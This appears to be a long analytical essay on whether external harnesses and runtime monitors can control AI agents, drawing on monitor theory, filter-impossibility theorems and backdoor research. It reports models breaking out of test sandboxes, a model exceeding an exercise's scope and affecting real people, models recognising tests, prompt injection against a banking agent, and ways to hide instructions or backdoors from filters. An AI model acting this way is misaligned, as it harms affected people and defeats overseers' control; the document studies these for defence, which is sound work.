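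The same component can do both jobs. For example, making the model write out its plan helps a weak model think and also gives the harness something to inspect. If an engineer deletes this step because a new model no longer needs the help, the harness loses that inspection point, and the task scores will not show the loss.

### Does the work have to become invisible?

The third premise is only a tendency. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic itself built a harness with separate agents for planning, generating and evaluating code. Long tasks still involve many calls, and each ends in an action or a reply that the harness can read, however much reasoning comes before it.

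Developers can also require visible steps that the model doesn't need. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a harness that blocks all tools until the agent returns a plan listing each stage of the task with the tool it intends to use. Ordinary software compares the list with a fixed map of permitted stages. If the plan doesn't conform, the agent gets two more tries by default before the harness escalates the problem. This restores a check before the first action, but a rather limited one. The list doesn't include the reasons for choosing each tool, and the harness logs only the standardised pairs, not the model's own wording.

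A larger challenge comes from *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review which finds that much of an agent's work is moving out of the model. The review groups what moves into three categories. Memory systems store what the agent has learned about users and past tasks. Skills are reusable documents that set out procedures the model would otherwise have to work out each time. Protocols are fixed, machine-readable formats for dealing with tools and other agents. In the review's example, a coding agent without these aids has to keep a project's structure, conventions and progress in a fragile prompt. With them, it reads the conventions from a file, calls tools through interfaces that reject malformed requests, and relies on the harness to sequence the steps and validate the results.

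Zhou and colleagues call these external structures inspectable, which weakens the third premise. A harness can read a skill document before the model does. It can also examine a new memory before storing it, a check that isn't possible in an agent with no memory system.

But mostly stored knowledge and procedure move out, while the judgement about how to apply them to a particular case stays in the model. Suppose the office agent has a skill document on handling customer data that includes an instruction to remove names "where appropriate". The trace will show that the model received the document, but not how it decided whether sending a file to finance was such a case. Externalisation gives the envelope a better record of what the model was told but much less information about what it concluded, so both trends can continue together.

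Putting material outside the model doesn't automatically make it a control either. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Floridi (2026) distinguishes guidance that the model can read from permission rules that the system enforces, and a skill document is guidance. He adds that some agents edit their own tools and configuration during a run. An agent with that ability can also change the checks in its harness, unless they are kept where it can't edit them.

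The first premise is true of checking but not of control in general. An agent without the password can't get into a system, even if no one is watching and its reasoning is hidden. Training is also a form of control, and it doesn't require anything to be visible when the agent acts.

### How much of the control can training carry?

Training affects what happens inside the call, which the envelope cannot control. Anthropic's tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes suggest that training can have a large effect. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

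Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and puts something outside that would help to finish the task (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). According to a Chinese news report on the test, the evaluation has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). The task descriptions may stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use what is outside.

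The report separately measures how often models reached outside or tried to, how often they used what was there, and how often they used it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. The rate for the last and most serious behaviour was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% probably refers to the second measure. The newest models still reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They mostly didn't use what they found, but a boundary that depended on models not looking for a way out would have failed in at least a fifth of scenarios.

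Anthropic's researchers don't fully know why the newer models do better. They think that training examples and practice environments involving boundaries may have helped. It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary work, since the scenarios were designed to tempt the models. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of transcripts from a separate set of Anthropic audits, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Cheema criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

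Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an evaluation in which Mythos 5 had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had routinely enabled internet access for its cyber tests, but has since stopped doing so. It could make that change without retraining the model or knowing its reasoning.

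Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the first, while the second keeps growing with capability and access. Treat the expected harm as the product of the two:

expected harm = probability of failure × damage per failure

A fall from 39% to 3.1% divides the probability by about 13. If a company responded by giving the agent access that let it do 20 times as much damage, the expected harm would still rise by more than half. The real probabilities are surely different from those in a test full of temptations, but good behaviour persuades companies to grant more access, so gains from training can make the remaining failures larger.

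The two kinds of control work together. 杨 reports that describing the sandbox in the model's instructions, and telling it to stop and report when it lacked permission, cut attempts to reach outside it by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and an action classifier that checked commands before they ran. With all three measures in place, the rate of the most serious behaviour fell to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. The classifier can block a command even when a model ignores its instructions, which work only because training has made the model inclined to follow them. Anthropic still cautions that these measures do not replace configuring the sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

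### Is the envelope necessary, and is it enough?

If an overseer sees only a model's inputs and proposed actions, and the reasoning between them happens in one call, then any checking by the overseer has to happen at the boundary of that call. To show that a deployment needs such control at all, we must also assume that training leaves some failures and that some of those failures would be harmful. The Siren results and the UK AISI incident make these assumptions reasonable for agents with substantial access, but they don't show that control is needed for an agent that only summarises documents and can't send them anywhere.

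The premises don't show that the envelope is enough. It would be enough only if every harmful act could be recognised from the inputs and the proposed action, and the first premise counts against this. The last check in the 12-call pipeline could compare the tool call with 11 earlier texts, while the single check in the newer design has only the request and the tool call. As reasoning moves into the model, control therefore depends more on the boundary check, even though that check has less evidence to use.

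Hidden reasoning matters less for some rules than for others. An envelope can enforce "never email a file to an address outside the company" by checking the address, whatever the model's reasoning. But it can't enforce "never send a file in order to embarrass a colleague" by inspecting the message, which might look exactly like a proper one.

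## Which rules can be enforced by watching actions alone?

Decades ago, computer scientists studied which rules a monitor can enforce on an untrusted program by watching its actions. Their results also apply to AI agents because they require almost no assumptions about how the program chooses those actions.

### Rules that forbid and rules that require

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the final state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is the set of runs that a rule allows.

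A safety property means that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ breaks the rule, it does so at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

where σᵢ is the first i steps of the run and β is any continuation. A liveness property means that some good thing eventually happens. No finite beginning α rules it out:

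for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

"Never email a file to an outside address" is a safety property. "Omar eventually gets the report" is a liveness property, because however long the agent delays, it could still send the report on the next turn. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Send Omar the report, and message nobody else first" combines a safety property, which forbids messaging anyone else before Omar gets the report, with a liveness property, which requires the agent to eventually send it.

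In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider identifies three constraints on a monitor that sees a program's steps one at a time and can only let the program continue or halt it. The monitor has to evaluate each run by itself. It can't allow a bad beginning on the grounds that later steps might correct it, because the program may stop first. And if it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that fits these constraints is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

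Suppose a customer pays for a service. The monitor can block the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Omar gets the report within ten turns" has a definite point of violation, and a monitor can prevent the violation by halting the agent after nine turns, but Omar still doesn't get the report. If the deadline is five o'clock, halting the agent doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing, so some safety properties are unenforceable too.

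When a monitor can enforce a rule, it refuses any step that would complete a violation, whatever reasoning led to that step.

### A guard with one bit of memory

One possible rule for the office agent is "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside." Schneider uses an almost identical rule to introduce the security automaton, a machine with a set of states and a list of the moves allowed from each.

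This automaton needs two states, "not read" and "read". It starts in "not read", where it allows every action. Reading a confidential file moves it to "read", and any other action leaves it in "not read". In "read", it allows every action except sending a message to someone outside the company, and no action returns it to "not read".

Suppose Dana works for an outside supplier, and the company has marked salaries.csv as confidential:

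| Event | Proposed action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file("sales_q3.csv") | Not read | Allow | Not read |
| 2 | send_message(to="Dana", text="Can we meet on Tuesday?") | Not read | Allow | Not read |
| 3 | read_file("salaries.csv") | Not read | Allow | Read |
| 4 | send_message(to="Omar", text="I have the salary file.") | Read | Allow | Read |
| 5 | send_message(to="Dana", text="Can we meet on Tuesday?") | Read | Block | Read |

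Schneider's monitor would halt the agent at event 5. An envelope could instead refuse the message and let the agent carry on. Schneider notes that giving a monitor this option does not let it enforce any more rules.

Events 2 and 5 are the same action and differ only in what came before them. A guard with no memory must either always allow an action or always block it. If it allows one confidential read r and one outside message m, it also allows r followed by m, which breaks the rule. To enforce the rule, it must ban either all confidential reads or all outside messages. A guard with one bit of memory can allow both, as long as the messages come first.

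The automaton depends on how reading and sending are defined. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition has to include them all. The office agent's run_command tool could open salaries.csv or contact an outside server, and the trace may show only the name of a script. A cautious designer would count every command as both a possible read and a possible outside message. The agent could then run one command and still report to Omar, but the guard would block a second command.

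The bit also has to last as long as the agent can access what it read. If the agent copies the salaries into an unmarked file, it can read that file in a new session and write to Dana while the automaton is still in "not read". Tools that track data flow in agents attach the label to the data instead of the session.

### Rules that remember more

Many useful rules need more than one bit. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compare two runs by a banking agent, each with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In one run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions. In the other, an attacker has planted an instruction in an email, and the money goes to an account that appears only in the email's text. To tell them apart, the guard has to remember every account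 the lookup returned, and apply the rule

transfer(p) ⇒ known_payee(p) at some earlier point

for every payee p.

Kekatos and colleagues tested such rules on recorded runs, using existing monitoring software. A general rule that financial actions need prior approval flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks, but also 44% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so this rule flagged every financial action. The rule about known payees flagged 70% of the attacks and 24% of the harmless runs. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the payee rule avoided flagging 75 that the general rule had flagged.

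Memory gives an attacker something new to corrupt. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the payee rule accepted 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by counting a payee as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

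Engineers are building languages for rules of this kind. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, in which developers can state that one tool call must come before another. But richer languages make rules harder to check. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that if a rule can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether the rule would ever block anything. If counters can only go up, and each is compared only with a fixed limit, a program can always determine this, and the rules can still express spending caps and quotas.

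Ray also extends Schneider's result to agents whose actions can't be undone. A gate that decides on each action before it happens can enforce a safety property if and only if it can determine whether the trace so far is still acceptable. Ray's examples for an email and payments assistant include a daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. Ordinary software can check both. Another example, "never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list", requires recognising personal data, and any judge used for this will sometimes make mistakes. The theorem assumes these judgements are correct, so its guarantee fails when they are wrong.

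### Guards that can delay or add actions

Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert its own. It can let the program continue as if an action had gone through, while holding that action back until the whole sequence turns out to be acceptable.

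This lets it enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. For these rules, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

Ray's example is the rule "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment". An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the program proposes a confirmation, then releasing both. A gate that has to decide at once can't, because if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped a program that was about to confirm. Letting the gate replace one action with another doesn't help it enforce such rules, though it can make blocking less disruptive.

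Delaying an action helps an agent's guard less when the agent needs a response to it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. The office agent's finished report could sit in an outbox until someone approves it. But if the agent asks Omar which format he wants, holding back the question also delays the work.

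### Rules about what would have happened otherwise

Even an edit automaton judges one run at a time, and some rules can't be judged that way. Take "secrets do not influence outputs", and suppose a confidential file says whether a merger is going ahead. Two agents read the file and then propose a meeting with Dana:

| | Merger is on | Merger is off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A proposes | Tuesday | Tuesday |
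| Agent B proposes | Tuesday | Thursday |

Agent A reveals nothing, while Agent B reveals whether the merger is on to anyone who knows how it picks the day. But if the merger is on, both agents leave identical traces, so a guard that checks only this trace has to treat them alike. B's message leaks information because B would have sent a different one if the file had said something else.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such rules. An ordinary property is a set of allowed traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it applies to everything a system might do. If T is the set of all traces a system can produce, one version of the secrecy rule is:

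for all t and t′ in T, if t and t′ have the same public inputs, they have the same public outputs

Showing a violation takes two traces, so this is a 2-safety rule. Other rules can require more traces. For example, if a system splits a secret into k parts and must never reveal all of them across its runs, showing a violation can take k traces.

Agents are also harder to check because the model usually picks its words at random, so Agent A might propose Thursday on some runs without leaking anything. An overseer would have to run the agent many times with each version of the file and compare how often it proposed each day.

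Blocking can also make a system violate a hyperproperty it previously satisfied, which never happens with a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a guard blocked the first two options, the system would always output the secret.

Running extra copies of a program can sometimes get around the single-run limit. *Gray-box runtime enforcement of hyperproperties* (Hsu, Oliveira da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called secure multi-execution. For the office agent, one copy would read the real merger file and could message only colleagues. The other would get a blank file, and only that copy could write to Dana. Messages to Dana couldn't depend on the merger because the copy writing them would never have seen the real file.

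*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) studies guards that can run extra copies of a program but can't inspect its code. The paper assumes that the program is deterministic and finishes with each input before taking the next. A language model's randomness wouldn't break the secrecy, but the two copies could diverge, and the one with the blank file might never write the message that Lena needs. The method also roughly doubles the cost of running the model and requires control over what the model reads, which an envelope doesn't have.

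### A stricter rule in place of the real one

A guard can still enforce secrecy by enforcing a stricter rule, as the two-state automaton does. Before the agent reads the merger file, its messages can't depend on the contents. Afterwards the agent can send nothing outside, whatever the file says. Two runs that differ only in the file's contents therefore produce the same outside messages, provided that marked files are the only way the secret can reach the agent. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow all enforce a rule that implies secrecy but is not equivalent to it.

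The drawback is that the guard blocks agent A as well as agent B. Suppose Lena gives her agent ten errands in one session, each ending in an outside message, and the second requires the salary file. The guard blocks the last nine messages, although eight of them have nothing to do with salaries. If each errand ran in a fresh session with no memory of the others, the guard would block only one message, but this works only if the errands don't depend on each other.

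A looser rule might block only messages that contain text from the file. This rule would let agent B send "Can we meet on Tuesday?", and no efficient filter is likely to catch every way of encoding a secret.

A tool that tracks data more closely stops fewer harmless programs, but it still stops some. Hsu and colleagues discuss a login page that also loads an advertisement from an untrusted source. A tool that tracks data flow stops the program when a value from the advertisement reaches the address to which the page sends passwords, even if the value is the correct address and no harm would follow.

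Hsu and colleagues show that a guard that doesn't know how a system works may have to alter some correct runs, as well as incorrect ones, to enforce a hyperproperty. Partial knowledge of the system helps it avoid this. *Predictive runtime enforcement* finds a similar benefit for some ordinary rules, where prior knowledge of a program lets a guard immediately release some actions that it would otherwise delay or block. Hidden reasoning can therefore lead an overseer to block messages that leak nothing. For example, an overseer has to block the agent's message to Dana to be sure it doesn't leak anything from the salary file, but could let it through if it could see that the agent had ignored the file when writing it.

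### What engineers do with controllers they don't trust

Engineers already use complicated software that they can't fully verify to control physical machines. In the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a simpler, well-understood controller serves as a backup. Decision software switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup can't recover.

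Engineers use a similar division of work, called a doer/checker design, in automated vehicles. A complex "doer" proposes an action, and a much simpler "checker" decides whether it is safe, without needing to know the reasons for it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. With an obstacle 65 metres ahead, the doer proposes holding this speed for another second. That would leave 45 metres, so the checker allows it. A second later the doer proposes the same again, which would leave 25 metres, so the checker overrides it and brakes.

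A shield does this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It blocks any action that could lead to a situation with no safe way out, whereas Schneider's monitor checks only whether the next step breaks the rule.

All three designs need a model of the environment to predict what an action will lead to, and a fallback known to be safe. For the car, the model is the physics of braking and the fallback is stopping, which is usually safe.

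A general-purpose computer agent has no comparable model. Ray points out that shields assume a finite model and a reliable test of whether a state is safe, whereas an agent's actions can contain unlimited data and the test may depend on a fallible judge. Even a crude model that records only whether each of 100 files has changed has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that methods that explore a system's possible states become unmanageable for tasks of realistic size. Monitors that check actions as they happen are more practical, but their guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

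Developers can write a partial model by hand. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has a contract that states what must be true of its inputs before a call and of its inputs and outputs afterwards. Rules can then refer to these calls, such as one requiring the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. This suits an airline's booking tools, but it is much harder to write a useful contract for run_command, which can do almost anything the computer can.

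The fallback is often missing too. Blocking an action can't add a violation of the safety property, but the agent still has to do something next. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that guards intercepted rule-breaking actions in up to 94% of episodes, but agents frequently failed to find an acceptable alternative before they ran out of turns. Ray ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. The gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. Ray attributes those 5 to how blocking changes what the agent does next.

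Stopping the office agent before it sends a report usually just makes Omar wait, but stopping an agent halfway through moving customer records between databases could leave both databases unusable. For a task like this, a designer can copy the databases beforehand and restore them if the guard intervenes. Restoring them would not retrieve any messages the agent had already sent to customers.

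## When does harmful behaviour look the same as harmless behaviour from outside?

If a harmful agent and a harmless one produce identical traces, an envelope has to treat them alike, as with the two agents that read the merger file. Giving the envelope more memory or a cleverer procedure doesn't change this. Neither does making its decisions partly random, because it would then block both agents equally often.

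If two agents send Omar the same report in the same circumstances, the report has the same effect on him, whatever either agent was planning. The resemblance between harmful and harmless behaviour matters when something outside the trace is different. One of the agents might behave badly later, when a particular input arrives, or the same action might have different effects depending on facts that the envelope doesn't have.

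### How far apart are the traces?

Usually the traces overlap without being identical. Harmful runs produce some traces more often than harmless runs do, and other traces less often. Statisticians measure the gap with the total variation distance, D. Take any set of traces, work out how likely a harmful run is to fall in it and how likely a harmless run is, and subtract. D is the largest difference that any set gives:

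D = max_R |P₁(R) − P₀(R)| = ½ Σ |P₁(τ) − P₀(τ)|

P₁ gives the probabilities for harmful runs and P₀ for harmless ones, R is a set of traces, and the sum is over every possible trace τ. D ranges from 0, when each trace is equally likely in both kinds of run, to 1, when the two kinds never produce the same trace.

Now let R be the set of traces that a guard blocks. Its false positive rate is P₀(R), the share of harmless runs it blocks. Its false negative rate is 1 − P₁(R), the share of harmful runs it lets through. Adding them gives

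false positive rate + false negative rate = 1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)] ≥ 1 − D

since no set can give a difference larger than D. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the same bound from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also describes a guard that reaches it: one that blocks every trace more likely to come from a harmful run than from a harmless one.

Suppose the office agent's traces differ only in who receives its messages:

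| Recipients in the trace | Share of harmless runs | Share of harmful runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues only | 85% | 5% | 80 points |
| A known supplier | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| An unknown address | 5% | 85% | 80 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 80 points, so D = 0.8 and the two error rates must add up to at least 20%. A guard that blocks only messages to unknown addresses stops 5% of harmless runs and misses 15% of harmful ones. If it also blocks messages to suppliers, the figures become 15% and 5%. The company can choose between these, but it can't get both rates down to 5%. To miss no harmful runs, the guard would have to block every run. A real guard's error rates will probably add up to more than 20%, because nobody knows the true percentages.

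Watching the same agent for longer can help, but *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on how much. If D is the distance for one run, the distance for m independent runs is at most 1 − (1 − D)^m. With D = 0.01, a hundred runs could raise the distance to at most 0.63, so the guard's error rates would still add up to at least 37%. A guard that needs all hundred runs to reach a verdict would also have let most of them through by then. If D is 0, the distance stays at 0 however many runs the guard observes.

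The formula applies to any guard, even one with unlimited computing power. Guards with ordinary computing power can fail even when D is close to 1, because they may not find the difference in the time they have.

### Ball and colleagues' theorems on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers an untrusted language model with one filter on its prompts and another on its outputs. The prompt filter reads the user's prompt and should reject it if it would lead to harmful output. The output filter reads the prompt and the model's reply, and should reject harmful replies.

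Designers may query the model while they build the prompt filter, but in use the filter has no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The filter also has to run much faster than the model, because a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could replace it. It has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, or it could succeed by rejecting everything. The paper represents innocent users by a program, G, that writes harmless prompts with plenty of random variation.

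The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a long computation to solve it, and extra processors don't help. The standard version, from 1996, starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two primes that only the puzzle's maker knows. Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. Squaring r repeatedly modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but cryptographers believe that when the primes are large enough, everyone except the maker has to do all t squarings in order.

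The prompt-filter theorem starts from any innocent generator G. For each one, there is an adversarial generator G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ with two properties:

- prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful output
- no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G

The proof relies on the random choices of wording in innocent prompts. G′ makes these choices using a string that looks random but contains a puzzle and an instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. M′ can recover the string from the prompt, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. The prompt looks ordinary to a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle. M′ almost always behaves like a normal model when it receives an innocent prompt.

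Solving the puzzle takes many successive steps, and a standard transformer would have to do most of them in its written chain of thought. Someone reading the chain of thought might therefore notice the model doing something odd, but neither filter can read it.

Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, including ones more powerful than the model, as long as their running time doesn't grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. These theorems rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a key that the attacker can use. Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. They show that if a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, can survive a given kind of rewriting, then a hidden instruction can too.

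The output-filter theorem shows that for every model M, there is a model M′ and a measure of harm such that the measure rates M′'s outputs as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from M's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the filter nor the model has access to it. In the proof, the outputs contain a puzzle that would take too long for either to solve, and only the measure of harm takes the solution into account.

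Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harmful output is easy to recognise. Their theorem therefore concerns outputs whose harm is very hard to work out in advance. Their less artificial example is a complex business plan for cutting costs that subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

Ball and colleagues conclude that "intelligence" cannot be separated from "judgment": developers can't make an AI system safe by leaving the thinking to a powerful untrusted model and the decisions about harm to filters outside it. They are partly responding to a 2025 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that this guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system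 at all. One possible answer is that two systems of equal ability, trained separately, may be less likely to both fail on the same action than either one is to fail on it alone.

### What the theorems leave open

The model M′ is an artificial construction. The theorem establishes that a vulnerable model exists for every innocent generator, which is enough to defeat a filter meant to work on any model. But it doesn't make any particular deployed model vulnerable, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) stress in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch. A company learns much less from the theorem about a model that it trained itself and has no reason to think anyone tampered with.

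The required gap in computing power is also larger than "significantly faster" might suggest. In Marinov and Fitzgerald's version, the model runs for time t, and the theorem covers filters limited to less than about t^ε successive steps. Here ε is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle. If t were a trillion steps and ε were 0.5, the theorem would cover filters limited to less than about a million steps. It wouldn't cover a filter that could run for a tenth as many steps as the model.

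*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, concludes that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability. That may be wise, but it is a stronger claim than the prompt-filter theorem supports. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, though attackers might be able to fool such a filter too.

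For an agent's envelope, the theorems' most important condition is that the filter must accept harmless material. The theorems concern filters that try to do this by judging content, so they don't rule out refusing a whole class of actions. If an envelope blocks every message to an address outside the company, nothing hidden in a message's text can get it past the check, but the envelope also blocks harmless messages.

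A company can also limit how much content can be hidden. The proofs apply only when prompts or outputs have a lot of random variation. An agent that can only choose one of 16 approved replies to a customer conveys at most four bits per reply, far too few to encode a puzzle. It could still choose the wrong reply, but a reviewer could read all 16 in advance and judge how much harm each could do.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

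Companies often decide how much access to give a model based on how it behaved in tests. This can go wrong when a model behaves badly only on rare inputs. Srivastava calculates that if one test input in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, a tester needs about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including at least one such input. With 1,000 tests, the chance is under 10%. The same input might be common in actual use, as snow is for a self-driving car whose owner lives in the mountains.

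Srivastava also shows that a tester with access to the model's internals can estimate the risk using a probe that detects when the bad behaviour is active. But this tester is also allowed to draw inputs from actual use, and the other testers aren't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better inputs, so an overseer who obtained the weights but kept the old test set shouldn't expect the same result.

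A malicious developer can make the triggers impossible to find in practice, however many tests the customer runs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company change the model's decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The company could then sell guaranteed approvals to the bank's customers.

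Their construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model checks each application for a valid signature hidden in small details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If it finds one, it changes its decision, and otherwise it behaves like the original model. To find an application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The method works on any model. Even someone who has seen several altered applications can't make a new one that triggers the backdoor.

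This result covers customers who can only query the model. For two special training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a customer with the full model and its training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. The developer follows the agreed training method exactly, except for secretly choosing the random numbers that training starts from.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends these results by adapting one of the 2022 methods to modern image classifiers, including transformers. In one test, on a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor made the classifier label ships as trucks 93% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%.

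In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct backdoors that even a detector with unlimited computing power and all the weights can't reliably find. They prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small. If it were 0.05, for example, any detector's false-positive and false-negative rates would add up to at least 95%. The proof requires a fixed random first layer, which language models don't normally have. They also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, where people without the secret key can produce misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides.

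A defender can sometimes reconstruct a backdoor's trigger rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that an attacker plants only by choosing the labels on training examples. If the attacker's training method can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same method to learn it. But the defender's examples must be representative of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers used in training.

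Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. For example, a program might add and subtract whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and get 15% of its inputs wrong. To compute 20 + 30 without giving the program that sum directly, the user picks a random number, such as 47. The user asks for 20 + 47, which is 67, and 30 − 47, which is 83 when only the last two digits count, then asks for 67 + 83, which gives 50. If errors are independent, at least one of the three steps goes wrong about 39% of the time, so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

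The only access this requires is the ability to query the program, so a harness could do it. But it also depends on knowing how the correct answers to different questions are related. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical rules. Nobody has such a rule for whether an agent should send a particular email.

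*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines the general limits of defence against backdoors with random triggers. When computing power is limited, defending a model can be easier than learning its task from scratch, but defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough for a function's workings to be hidden.

An envelope has an advantage over a tester because it is present when the trigger arrives. If a backdoored office agent responds to a trigger by proposing to email salaries.csv to a stranger, the envelope can block the message as it could any other. An undetectable backdoor makes a good test record weak evidence for giving an agent more access, but it doesn't make the actions it causes look harmless.

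### When the effect comes later

Sometimes the harm depends on facts outside the trace, even when nobody has tampered with the agent. Suppose Lena asks the office agent to write a script that deletes files older than 90 days, which the company will run next month on another machine. The script is harmless if that machine stores temporary copies, but destructive if it holds the only copies of the company's contracts. In both cases, the envelope receives the same action, saving a file.

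To tell a harmful script from a harmless one, the company would need to know the script's contents, the machine it will run on, the permissions it will have there, and whether backups exist. Even the full code may not be enough, because no general method can determine what every program will do. The company could test the script on a copy of the machine, but it might miss a problem that appears only under rare conditions, just as Srivastava's testers do.

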